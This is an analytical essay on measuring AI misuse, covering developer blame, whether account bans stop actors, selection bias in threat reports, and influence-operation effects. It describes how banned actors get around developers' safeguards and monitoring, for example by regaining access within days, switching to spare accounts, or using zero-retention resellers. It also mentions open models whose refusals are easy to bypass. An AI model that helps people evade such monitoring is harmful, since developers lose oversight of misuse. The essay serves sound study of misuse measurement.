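Defenders of the marginal standard can accept all of this and still use their figure to decide what a developer's safety team should do next, which is a separate question from whether the developer shares the blame for an incident. Suppose the team has time to deal with only one of two gangs. The larger gang takes $100,000 a month with the developer's model, but after a ban it would quickly switch to a rival's, so banning it would prevent only $5,000 of losses. The smaller gang takes $50,000 a month and has no substitute, so a ban would prevent all of it. The developer may deserve more blame for the larger gang, but if the team deals with the larger gang first, the public loses an extra $45,000 that month.

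The distinction between direct and total harm supports this reply. Richens and colleagues describe two cases with identical causal models. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to stop Eve from torturing him to death. Most people think Alice harmed Bob in the first case but not in the second. Richens and colleagues conclude that the question "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer, since direct harm is the relevant measure for the theft and total harm for the shooting. By the same reasoning, direct harm is the better guide to a developer's blame, and total harm to its team's priorities.

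A marginal figure also helps keep precautions in proportion. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for downloadable models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. This is a sensible use of limited effort. But as the best closed models improve, a downloadable model that would have needed an audit one year will need only light checks the next, even if criminals can do just as much harm with it. The accumulation argument applies to such a rule unless someone also sets a limit on the total.

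Some defenders of the standard definition of harm concede more broadly that harm matters less in ethics than people suppose. On this view, a developer could have acted wrongly even if it harmed nobody. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that the most elaborate defence of this position, by the philosopher Neil Feit, fails.

Even if blame and priority are separate questions, it remains open whether blame should influence priority. Many people think they have a stronger duty to avoid doing harm than to prevent harm by others. Richens and colleagues represent a similar attitude with λ, the extra weight an agent gives to harm it causes. Suppose the safety team counts each dollar of prevented loss once and adds λ for each dollar that its own model would no longer help steal. Dealing with the larger gang is then worth 5,000 + 100,000λ and the smaller one 50,000 + 50,000λ, so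 the larger gang takes priority once λ exceeds 0.9. A team that cares only about total losses would set λ at zero, and no data on the two gangs could show that it should choose a different number.

People also disagree about whether a developer may treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed. In the three-model example, a developer that withdraws alone reduces the criminal's chance of success by 3.2 percentage points. If its withdrawal persuades one rival to follow, the chance falls by 19.2 points, to 80%. If the withdrawal instead draws a new, less careful company into the market, the chance may not fall at all.

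## Would the actor have used another tool, and does a ban stop them?

Model contribution and prevented harm both depend on what the actor could do instead. A scammer who loses access to a model might use a rival's, download one, hire people or open another account with the same developer. Criminologists use the term displacement for a blocked actor's move to another tool, account, method or target. If an equally good replacement is easy to get, the scammer only has to spend time and effort switching.

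Suppose a scam takes *h* dollars a month with a model and would take *s* dollars a month with the best replacement, and that switching halts the scam for *d* months. Over *T* months, losing the model reduces the scam's takings by:

hT − s(T − d) = (h − s)T + sd

The scammer loses (h − s)T by using a worse tool and sd by being interrupted. The formula gives model contribution if T is the time the scam ran with the model, and prevented harm if T is the time it would have run after the ban. The table shows the prevented harm for a scam that takes $40,000 a month, would have run for another year and needs about a week (a quarter of a month) to switch tools.

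| Best replacement | Monthly takings with it | Harm prevented by the ban |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $480,000 |
| A weaker model | $30,000 | $127,500 |
| An equally good model | $40,000 | $10,000 |

The replacement can differ between measuring a model's contribution and measuring a ban's effect. The model's contribution depends on the baseline the analyst chooses, which usually excludes the model itself. After a ban, however, the actor may return to the same model through another account. A model with no serious rival can therefore contribute a great deal to an operation even if a ban barely interrupts that operation.

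### How good the replacements are

The replacement that developers can do least about is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to a combined measure of ability from the research group Epoch AI. The gap seems to be wider in hacking. A finding from October 2026 listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

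The estimates also depend on the test. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open models train on public test questions, deliberately or not. If so, the smaller estimates overstate how good a replacement these models are.

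The lag between closed and open models matters only for tasks that need the newest models. If a hacker needs an ability that open models will have in six months, a closed developer that withholds it can delay the harm by about six months, which gives defenders time to prepare. A model from years ago may be good enough to translate a scammer's messages, so the lag makes almost no difference for that task. According to OpenAI, the scam operations it banned in 2025 mostly used AI for this kind of work.

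Open models also have advantages for criminals. They are much cheaper to run than closed ones, as The Decoder noted in its coverage of the British findings, and their safeguards are easy to bypass. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. A hacker may get more done with a slightly worse model that never refuses than with a better one that keeps refusing.

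Even so, many actors go to some trouble to use closed models. The operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report used ChatGPT even though OpenAI doesn't offer it in China and capable Chinese models were free to download. According to Anthropic, one Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. Criminals also sell stolen access to AI services. Buyers would have less reason to pay for it if free models were just as useful, although they are also paying for computing power and the cover of someone else's account. These choices suggest that *s* is often lower than *h*, but they don't show how much lower.

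### Using several models and switching between them

Developers often report that an actor used more than one company's models. The models often do different jobs, so this is limited evidence that one could easily have replaced another. In the Chinese dating-app scheme, Claude wrote the fake profiles' messages, a small model from another provider suggested replies for the paid workers, and a third model edited the profile pictures. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a Russian operator who wrote articles with ChatGPT and apparently made images with Google's Gemini. Such actors clearly know how to get access to other companies' models, but this doesn't show that Gemini would have written the articles as well as ChatGPT did.

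The campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi is better evidence, because ChatGPT refused to help plan it. The user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, made the request in mid-October 2025. By the end of the month, the user had asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign. The report covered five of the six themes in the original plan, so the refusal seems to have delayed the campaign by two weeks at most and changed it little. In other reports, the user claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines.

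The campaign had almost no audience. OpenAI found no YouTube video with more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals are a likelier explanation for the small audience than the refusal, especially since similar Chinese campaigns have often failed to attract one.

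Actors banned from one service have also turned up on another. In October 2025, OpenAI said an influence operation Anthropic had exposed that year was linked to the same actor as "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. Later, after OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on its own service, Anthropic found the Kenyan operator who wrote tweets in batches of 50. These cases are consistent with displacement, but the actors may have been using both services all along. To tell the difference, the companies would have to compare the dates and volume of activity on each service.

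### What happens after a ban

The quickest documented return after a ban is in Anthropic's September 2026 report. In May, the company banned accounts linked to the platform that gave virologists access to AI models, and worked with partners to shut down the networks the platform relied on. The operator regained access within days and was developing the platform with Claude again within weeks. The platform's customers kept reaching Anthropic's models, and the chikungunya research continued, with Claude helping to edit its write-ups.

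A well-funded organisation may not need even a few days to get around a ban. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second group. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in the campaign between May and July 2026. The first ban therefore prevented little, although the operators had to pay for spare accounts.

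Some actors change their methods when they return after a ban. The Russian operation "Stop News" used AI-generated images unusually heavily before OpenAI exposed it in 2024. When it returned to ChatGPT, it requested far fewer images and focused on text and video scripts, while using other companies' tools to make videos. The French agency VIGINUM also found that the operation used far fewer AI images after OpenAI and Meta published their reports. Publicity may have made the images a liability, which would be an effect of the reporting rather than the ban.

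A ban on chatbot accounts may not affect the rest of an operation. OpenAI banned the accounts behind "Nine—emdash Line", a likely Chinese operation that posted about the Philippines and other countries. Some of the operation's accounts on X continued to operate after the ban, and a Philippine news site independently found and wrote about them.

The effect of a ban also depends on what the model was used for. A ban immediately disrupts an operation that needs new messages every day, but an operation that used the model to build software can keep using that software. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on the service's own computers with a local model, so Anthropic's ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance. In such a case, the model's contribution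 could be very large even though the ban prevents almost no harm.

These cases can't show how often bans work. An actor who gives up leaves nothing to write about, so published cases may exaggerate the rate of return. But a developer can't see an actor who returns undetected or moves to a model on a private computer, so its records may understate displacement.

### Evidence from other crackdowns

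Criminologists have studied displacement for decades and usually find it less complete than people fear. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit, such as better lighting or locks. They found displacement in 26% of the 574 checks for it. In 27%, they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the places or targets that the measure covered, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

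The 26% is the share of checks that found displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. To estimate how much crime moved, Guerette and Bowers used 13 studies with enough data to compare the crime prevented in one area with the crime displaced nearby. When crime moved, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction in the original area, so the measures were still worthwhile.

A closer comparison to AI misuse is the market for "booters", websites that knock other sites offline for a fee by flooding them with traffic. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used five years of attack data to study what happened after police and others acted against them. Their method was an interrupted time series, which uses the pattern before an intervention to predict what would have happened without it. In simplified form, the model is:

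log(expected attacks in week t) = a + bt + seasonal terms + cD

Here *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets the trend. D is 1 in the weeks when the intervention might have had an effect and 0 otherwise, so *c* measures the departure from the expected pattern. In December 2018, the FBI led an operation that combined website seizures with arrests, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. In the model, a fall of a third means *c* is about −0.41, because e^−0.41 is about two-thirds. Over ten weeks, the operation prevented about as many attacks as would normally have occurred in a little over three weeks.

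The calculation would be wrong if something else had reduced attacks in the same weeks. A difference-in-differences comparison helps by subtracting the change in a similar group that the intervention did not reach. For example, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning young people in the UK that using booters was illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on UK targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. To use invented figures, if UK attacks had stayed at 100 a week while American attacks rose from 100 to 130, the estimated effect would be (100 − 100) − (130 − 100) = −30 attacks a week. This estimate assumes that attacks in both countries would have followed the same trend without the campaign.

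The study counted attacks across the whole market, so its estimates already allow for customers of a closed booter switching to another. A developer that counts only activity on its own service can't account for users who move elsewhere. Collier and colleagues found that closing a single booter usually reduced attacks only briefly, while broader action had a longer effect. When a large hacking forum closed its section for booter advertisements, attacks fell for 13 weeks. By analogy, a ban by one AI developer should achieve less than joint action by several developers and the companies that resell access to their models.

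Studies of social media removals are also fairly encouraging. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) examined Reddit's 2015 ban of two hateful forums. Many of the forums' users left Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver et al., 2021) followed two other communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, although one also showed signs of becoming more extreme.

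A study of fake accounts suggests that the effect of a ban can fade within weeks. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) worked with Twitter to disable most of the accounts that 27 merchants had created for sale. Of the accounts the researchers bought right after this, 90% were already suspended. Of those they bought two weeks later, 54% were, so the merchants had begun to recover.

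### Is an AI account easier to replace?

An AI account is probably more like the merchants' stock than like a forum or a booter. A ban costs a forum its audience and a booter the name its customers know, but an AI account has neither, and a new one works as well on its first day as the old one did. Actors also increasingly store their instructions in reusable files. In its influence cases, Anthropic found files of doctrine repeated almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. An operator with such files can set up a new account, or perhaps a different company's model, with little extra work.

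The strongest reason to expect bans to do more than this is that the best models are still better at some tasks, particularly long hacking operations, than the models a banned actor would switch to. But a ban takes that advantage away only if the developer also recognises the actor if they come back. Anthropic says it builds detectors for the behaviour of the groups it bans, which could make each return shorter than the last, but it hasn't published figures showing whether this happens.

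The evidence suggests that a ban delays a determined actor by days or weeks if the work is routine writing or translation, and possibly much longer if it needs a leading model. Casual offenders may give up altogether, as many of Reddit's users did, but developers rarely write about them. A ban can also push an actor to a model on a private computer, where no developer will see what the actor does next.

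Developers could settle much of this by agreeing to look for banned actors on one another's services and publish how long each took to return. They would have to count actors who haven't reappeared as "not seen yet" rather than as stopped. They could also report how much output each operation lost. If an operation published 100 articles a week before a ban, none for two weeks after it and then 60 a week for the next ten, it lost half of the 1,200 articles expected over those twelve weeks.

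Outsiders could do part of this work now. Anthropic published a sample of the websites in the French news network it banned, so a researcher could count the new articles on those sites each week before and after the ban. The researcher could then compare the change with that in similar networks that no developer had yet acted against. The count would include articles written with any model, even one running on the operators' own machines.

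## Are the reported cases representative of misuse?

The cases in threat reports are a tiny and unusual part of what developers act against. Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June. Its September threat report covers the same months but describes only a small selection of operations. Anthropic says these "aren't typical misuse" but are the most notable and novel it has found. The case studies show what misuse can look like, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens or how serious it usually is.

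### How a case gets into a threat report

A case appears in a threat report only if the misuse happens on the developer's own service, the developer detects it, investigators look into it, and someone judges it worth publishing. Some kinds of misuse are much more likely than others to meet all of these conditions.

Developers can't see misuse of a model run on a private computer, and they can miss some misuse on their own services. The platform that gave virologists access to Claude used a "zero data retention" service, so Anthropic had no record of what was said in the conversations. Anthropic found the platform only after a safety filter blocked a grant application that it would normally have allowed.

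Misuse is easiest to detect when a single request looks dangerous. In the Chinese dating-app scheme, the instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed how the operators made money or that they were deceiving users. A Russian procurement manager who used Claude to get around European export controls asked for price quotes and tender documents, which each seemed mundane. Misuse that consists of innocent-looking requests is therefore probably underrepresented among reported cases.

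Investigators then choose which leads to follow. Anthropic's filter had blocked every exchange about the chikungunya grant, but the company investigated further because of the subject and the link to a military institute. A blocked request from an unknown individual would presumably get less attention. Novel cases are also more likely to be published. A twentieth romance scam using the same methods as the first nineteen adds little to a threat report, even though it counts just as much towards a base rate.

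The table shows the combined effect of these choices for a hypothetical service with a million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to people who misuse it. The two percentages in each row are the shares of minor and severe cases that pass that stage.

| Stage | Minor cases | Severe cases | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the service | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| Detected (20% and 50%) | 1,980 | 50 | 2.5% |
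| Investigated (5% and 80%) | 99 | 40 | 29% |
| Published (2% and 50%) | 2 | 20 | 91% |

The 22 published cases are about one in 450 of all misuse cases. Nine in ten of the published cases are severe, compared with one in a hundred of all cases. A severe case is 2.5 times as likely as a minor one to be detected, 16 times as likely to be investigated once detected, and 25 times as likely to be published once investigated, so it is 1,000 times as likely to appear in the report. Most of the distortion comes from decisions the developer makes after detection, so the developer could correct much of it by publishing the number of cases at each stage.

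Severe cases can also be harder to detect, because skilled actors hide better. Anthropic notes that openly malicious intent is often a sign that an actor is unsophisticated. If the developer in the table detected only 2% of severe cases, it would publish about one of them alongside the two minor ones. Its report would still make typical misuse look too severe, even though the developer had missed 98 of the 100 severe cases.

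### What the number of bans shows

Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives neither the total number of accounts nor a breakdown of bans by type of harm, so outsiders can't use it to estimate the rate of fraud or hacking among users by dividing bans by accounts.

Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. The operator in Bangladesh used 29 accounts, and the Alibaba campaign used more than 3,500 at its peak. By contrast, the orthopoxvirus grant application came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

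Some bans are mistakes. Of the 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, Anthropic granted 42,000, or about 11%. If the users who didn't appeal would have succeeded just as often, about 1.2 million of the bans were wrong. The real number is probably lower, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and a later update (Anthropic, 2025) reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Bans fell by more than a third and then, within a year, rose to over 16 times that lower figure. Misuse is unlikely to have followed the same path. One possible reason for the rise is that the company now counts more offences. Its 2025 description of bans mentioned only violations of its usage policy, while the 2026 version adds violations of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries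 may use Claude.

### Why rising counts are ambiguous

The same problem affects the hacking accounts that Anthropic graded with its AI Risk Enablement Score. The higher-risk share rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and it could explain the whole rise. Suppose 1,000 lower-risk and 500 higher-risk accounts were active in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 20% of each group in the first half, it would have found 200 lower-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, a higher-risk share of 33%. If it still caught 20% of the lower-risk accounts in the second half but caught 50% of the higher-risk ones, it would have found 200 lower-risk and 250 higher-risk accounts. The higher-risk share would have risen to 56% with no change in how people were using Claude.

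Guru and colleagues see the growth in requests for help inside networks that were already breached as a sign of real change. They may be right, but those requests come from the same sample of banned accounts, so they are not independent evidence. The next set of figures will be even harder to compare, because Anthropic has since expanded its detectors to look for the techniques that high-scoring accounts used.

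Guru and colleagues selected 832 accounts from those banned for malicious hacking and found that 560 of them (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. Jengar (2026), in *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic*, wrongly applied this finding to every account Anthropic had banned.

Trends in report counts can mislead, as reports of child sexual abuse material show. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports from American technology companies, recorded 67,000 connected to AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned images from the public web before training its models on them. The scan looked for matches with known abuse images, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS), so these reports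 did not concern images made with AI. After human reviewers checked them, Amazon concluded that 99.6% were false positives and withdrew them, leaving 4,376.

The rest of the increase could still be serious. The other categories NCMEC lists for 2025 add up to at least 330,000 reports, about five times the total for 2024. Companies may also be missing a lot of AI-generated material. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted material labelled only about 11,000.

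### Counts from a defined search

Searching a fixed population over a fixed period avoids some of these problems because it also counts unremarkable cases. The best example in Anthropic's September report is its 30-day search for research linked to adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 efforts, most of them ordinary science. By contrast, all five of the biology case studies are worrying because Anthropic chose them for that reason.

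The search does not give a useful rate, because Anthropic says only that "some" of the 35 had notable potential for harm. Five would be 14%, and ten would be 29%. Either figure would cover only researchers whom Anthropic could connect to those institutions, so it would miss the ones who hid their affiliation best. An analyst also cannot multiply 35 by twelve to get a yearly total, because many of the same projects would appear again the next month.

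### What observed cases are good for

Selected cases can still be useful evidence if analysts combine them with other kinds. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the question of whether people will misuse an AI system into three stages:

1. **Plausibility:** can the system do the harmful task at all? Testers try to make it do so, often before release.
2. **Performance:** how well does it do the task, and is it better, cheaper or easier than the alternatives? Researchers use standard tests, experiments and cost models. The laboratory trial with 153 novices belongs here.
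3. **Observed use:** do people actually use it this way? The evidence comes from developers' monitoring, outside investigations and incident databases.

The last stage matters because experts often guess wrongly about what people will do. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviets break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

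Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking three things about observed misuse: what exactly people used the system for, who they were, and how often it happened. In one of their examples, analysts worry that terrorists will ask a chatbot how to make a chemical weapon, but the terrorists instead use it to plan the timing and location of an attack. Analysts could discover that mistake from a single case, but they would need a great many cases, collected without selection, to learn how common such planning was. Threat reports are therefore good evidence of who misused a system and what they used it for, but weak evidence of how often it happened.

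A larger collection of cases can be just as unrepresentative as a small one if the hidden cases differ from the known ones, and people may trust it more because of its size. Past misuse is also an uncertain guide to future misuse, since people who ignored one model may find the next one worth using.

### Incident databases

Incident databases cover many developers, and outsiders can add cases that no company has reported. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that began in November 2020 and had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025 (Hoffmann, 2025, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*). The database includes accidents and biased decisions as well as deliberate misuse.

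The database depends on journalists, so it overrepresents incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate. Hoffmann warns that the mix of recorded incidents may not match how common each kind is. The OECD's incident monitor has the same limitation because it gathers its cases from news articles. If newspapers cover AI scams less, the number of recorded scams can fall even if there are more victims.

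The unit of counting also varies, since one entry may describe a single event while another combines several related events that the media treated as one story. Some harms, such as the effect on students of relying too much on AI, never appear because they don't happen as separate incidents. Some entries come from developers' own disclosures. One of Hoffmann's examples of misuse is a report by Microsoft and OpenAI about state-sponsored hackers, so the database can't be used to check that report independently.

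Hoffmann uses the database to identify the different ways AI leads to harm, a purpose it suits better. She derived six from a close study of more than 200 incidents, then tested them on a random sample of 200. The sample was representative of the database, but random sampling can't correct for any bias in which incidents the database includes.

### The withdrawn ransomware estimate

Researchers can go wrong when they estimate a rate without evidence about individual cases. For example, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024. The working paper, by researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, attributed 2,272 of the attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" groups, but its summary claimed that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

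Siegel and colleagues labelled eight groups as users of AI and counted all 2,272 of their attacks, whether or not there was any sign of AI in them. The result therefore depended heavily on a few labels. LockBit accounted for 815 of the attacks, so removing its label alone would have reduced the share from 81% to 52%.

Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it presented no evidence that the groups used AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT Sloan removed the paper and said it was being updated. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it.

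In remarks quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont also argued that companies responding to attacks keep finding the same old causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is good evidence about how attackers get in, but those attackers could still have used AI to write the malware or the ransom note. The 80% figure had no adequate basis, and its withdrawal doesn't show what the true share was.

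A better study would examine a random sample of attacks and report the unclear ones separately. If investigators found signs of AI use in 10 out of 100 attacks, ruled it out in 30 and couldn't tell in the other 60, the evidence would show only that between 10% and 70% of the attacks in the sample involved AI.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Developers could begin by publishing comparable rates. Suppose one developer bans 300 accounts for fraud out of 30 million, and another bans 200 out of 5 million. The first has more cases, but the second has four times the rate, at 40 per million accounts instead of 10. These rates are comparable only if both companies define "fraud" and "account" the same way and count over the same period. European law already requires standard templates for some reporting, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) uses them for the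 services the law covers. Even with shared definitions, the second developer's higher rate might only mean that it was better at catching fraud.

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how much a developer misses. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For misuse, the two catches would come from two detectors searching the same accounts over the same period. If the first finds n₁ cases, the second finds n₂, and m cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

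N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose an automated filter finds 400 accounts engaged in fraud. Human investigators, who haven't seen the filter's results, find 100, of which 40 are also on the filter's list. The filter caught 40% of the investigators' cases, so it presumably catches about 40% of all cases, which would put the total at about 400 / 0.4 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 460 different accounts, which leaves about 540 that nobody found. With lists of this size, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 770 to 1,230.

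The method assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that being caught by one doesn't change an account's chance of being caught by the other. But investigators often start from the filter's alerts, as Anthropic's did in the chikungunya case. If that raised the overlap from 40 to 80, the estimate would fall to 500. Careless actors would also tend to appear on both lists, making the estimate too low. If the filter caught crude scams and the investigators looked only for subtle ones, the overlap might be 10 and the estimate 4,000. The method also requires both lists to be free of false alarms, and it can't count accounts that neither detector could have found.

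Random audits of accounts would provide the best evidence, because they include accounts that no detector has flagged. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which its detectors have flagged 10,000. Auditors examine 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged accounts, chosen at random, and find misuse in 300 of the flagged accounts and 2 of the unflagged ones. Across the whole service, these rates imply 3,000 flagged cases and about 1,980 unflagged ones. The base rate of misuse is therefore about 0.5% of accounts, and the detectors find about 60% of cases.

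The main weakness is that the auditors found only 2 cases among unflagged accounts, so the true number of unflagged cases could be anywhere from about 240 to 7,100. If they checked 20,000 unflagged accounts and found 40 cases, the range would narrow to between 1,400 and 2,700. Even that sample would be too small for very rare misuse. If the auditors found no bioweapons work in 20,000 accounts, the rate would probably be below 1 in 6,700, but the service could still have 150 such accounts.

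An audit depends on the auditors' ability to recognise misuse. They would need to review whole accounts rather than single conversations, and they could not check services that keep no data. Nearly all the unflagged users would be innocent, so the developer would have to protect their privacy, perhaps by giving auditors summaries with identifying details removed.

Goldstein and Sastry pointed out in 2024 that no third party was verifying whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. An outside auditor could test this for rare and severe misuse by planting accounts that imitate known operations. If the developer caught 12 of 40 planted accounts, its detection rate for operations of that kind would be about 30%. If it also caught six real operations in a year, that rate would suggest a true total of about 20. That total would be too low if real operators hid better than the auditor's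 imitations.

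## Do AI-assisted influence operations change what people think or do?

Even a complete count of influence operations would not show what they achieved. An operation has to produce content, get people to see it, persuade some of them and get some of those to act. In simplified form:

people who act = people reached × share who pay attention × share persuaded × share of those who act

Suppose 100,000 people scroll past a post, 5% of them read it, it persuades 10% of the readers, and 2% of those change their vote. The post has changed 10 votes. If a model makes the post twice as persuasive, it changes 20. If the model instead lets the operator publish ten times as many posts, but together they still get only 5,000 reads, the total stays at 10. Researchers know much less about exposure, which probably limits most operations, than about production and persuasion, where a model can clearly help.

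### What changed when a propaganda site adopted AI

The best evidence on how AI affects the production of propaganda comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site run by a Russian influence operation. The site spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, and surrounded them with ordinary news to look genuine. Until September 2023, it copied that news almost word for word, mainly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and a hyperpartisan American site. On 20 September, its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a chosen slant. They published some of the model's notes with the articles by mistake, which let researchers date the change.

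Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 articles the site posted between April and November 2023, which they had collected before the operation became public. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site also focused more on guns and crime, even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. Wack and colleagues also report a wider range of topics, but they measured how mixed the topics were within an average article, which isn't quite the same as how many subjects the site covered.

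The researchers tested persuasiveness by surveying 880 Americans using articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

This case is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much a model contributes. Investigators usually have to guess what an actor would have done without the model, but this site operated for months without one and then with one, apparently with the same aims. Its output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level. If the model caused the whole increase, it accounted for 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%, of the later output.

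That figure could easily be wrong. There was no comparison site to help rule out other causes, such as the operators hiring staff or receiving more money at the same time. Output had also fallen sharply in the two months before the change. Wack and colleagues sensibly used the busier, earlier months as their baseline, but the slump suggests something else was happening at the site. The result also depends on what the model replaced, which was copying. An operation that had been paying people to write original articles might have saved more money but gained less output.

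The 58% is also a share of the articles, and the study has no data on how many people read them, so it doesn't measure the share of the harm. DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The rewritten articles helped the site look real, but the copied articles it ran earlier had already done so.

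Production was cheap for some operations even before AI. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months, many of them copied. By contrast, Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts during the 2016 US election, had a team of 400 producing almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A model saves the most for operators who want large amounts of original material.

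A single developer can do little to restrict the production of material for influence operations, because an operator can find another model that will comply when one refuses. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked 17 models to write posts supporting claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. The share of responses that left the claim out or made it less harmful ranged from 9% for one Mistral model to 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

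### Who saw the Russian posts in 2016

The most detailed study of exposure uses data from before generative AI. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tracked 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 election. The polling company YouGov surveyed them in April, just before the vote, and after it. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these users followed and searched them for posts from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian.

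About 63% of the users had at least one Russian post in their timelines, which implies some 32 million Americans, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median user's timeline contained no Russian posts. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

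Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their timelines changed more between surveys. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and people's positions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. For all but one of the 18 outcomes on issues and polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. They estimated that exposure shifted the vote 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

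At the upper end of that interval, the posts would have caused a net switch of 0.78 points from Hillary Clinton to Trump among Twitter users. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so this would be about 0.16 points among all adults. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would have moved by about 0.33 points. That is more than Trump's margin of about 0.2 points in Michigan, but less than half of his margin in Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, each of which he won by less than 0.8 points. Winning Michigan alone would not have made Clinton president. This estimate assumes that Twitter users voted at the same rate as other adults, that users in these states were typical, and that the posts had no influence beyond Twitter.

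The study has important limits. Eady and colleagues knew which posts were in people's timelines but not which ones people saw. Exposure wasn't random, so other differences between people with more and less exposure could have hidden an effect. The study covered only one platform and left out the hacked documents whose release Russia allegedly arranged. Because so much of the exposure was among committed Republicans, the results can't show how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

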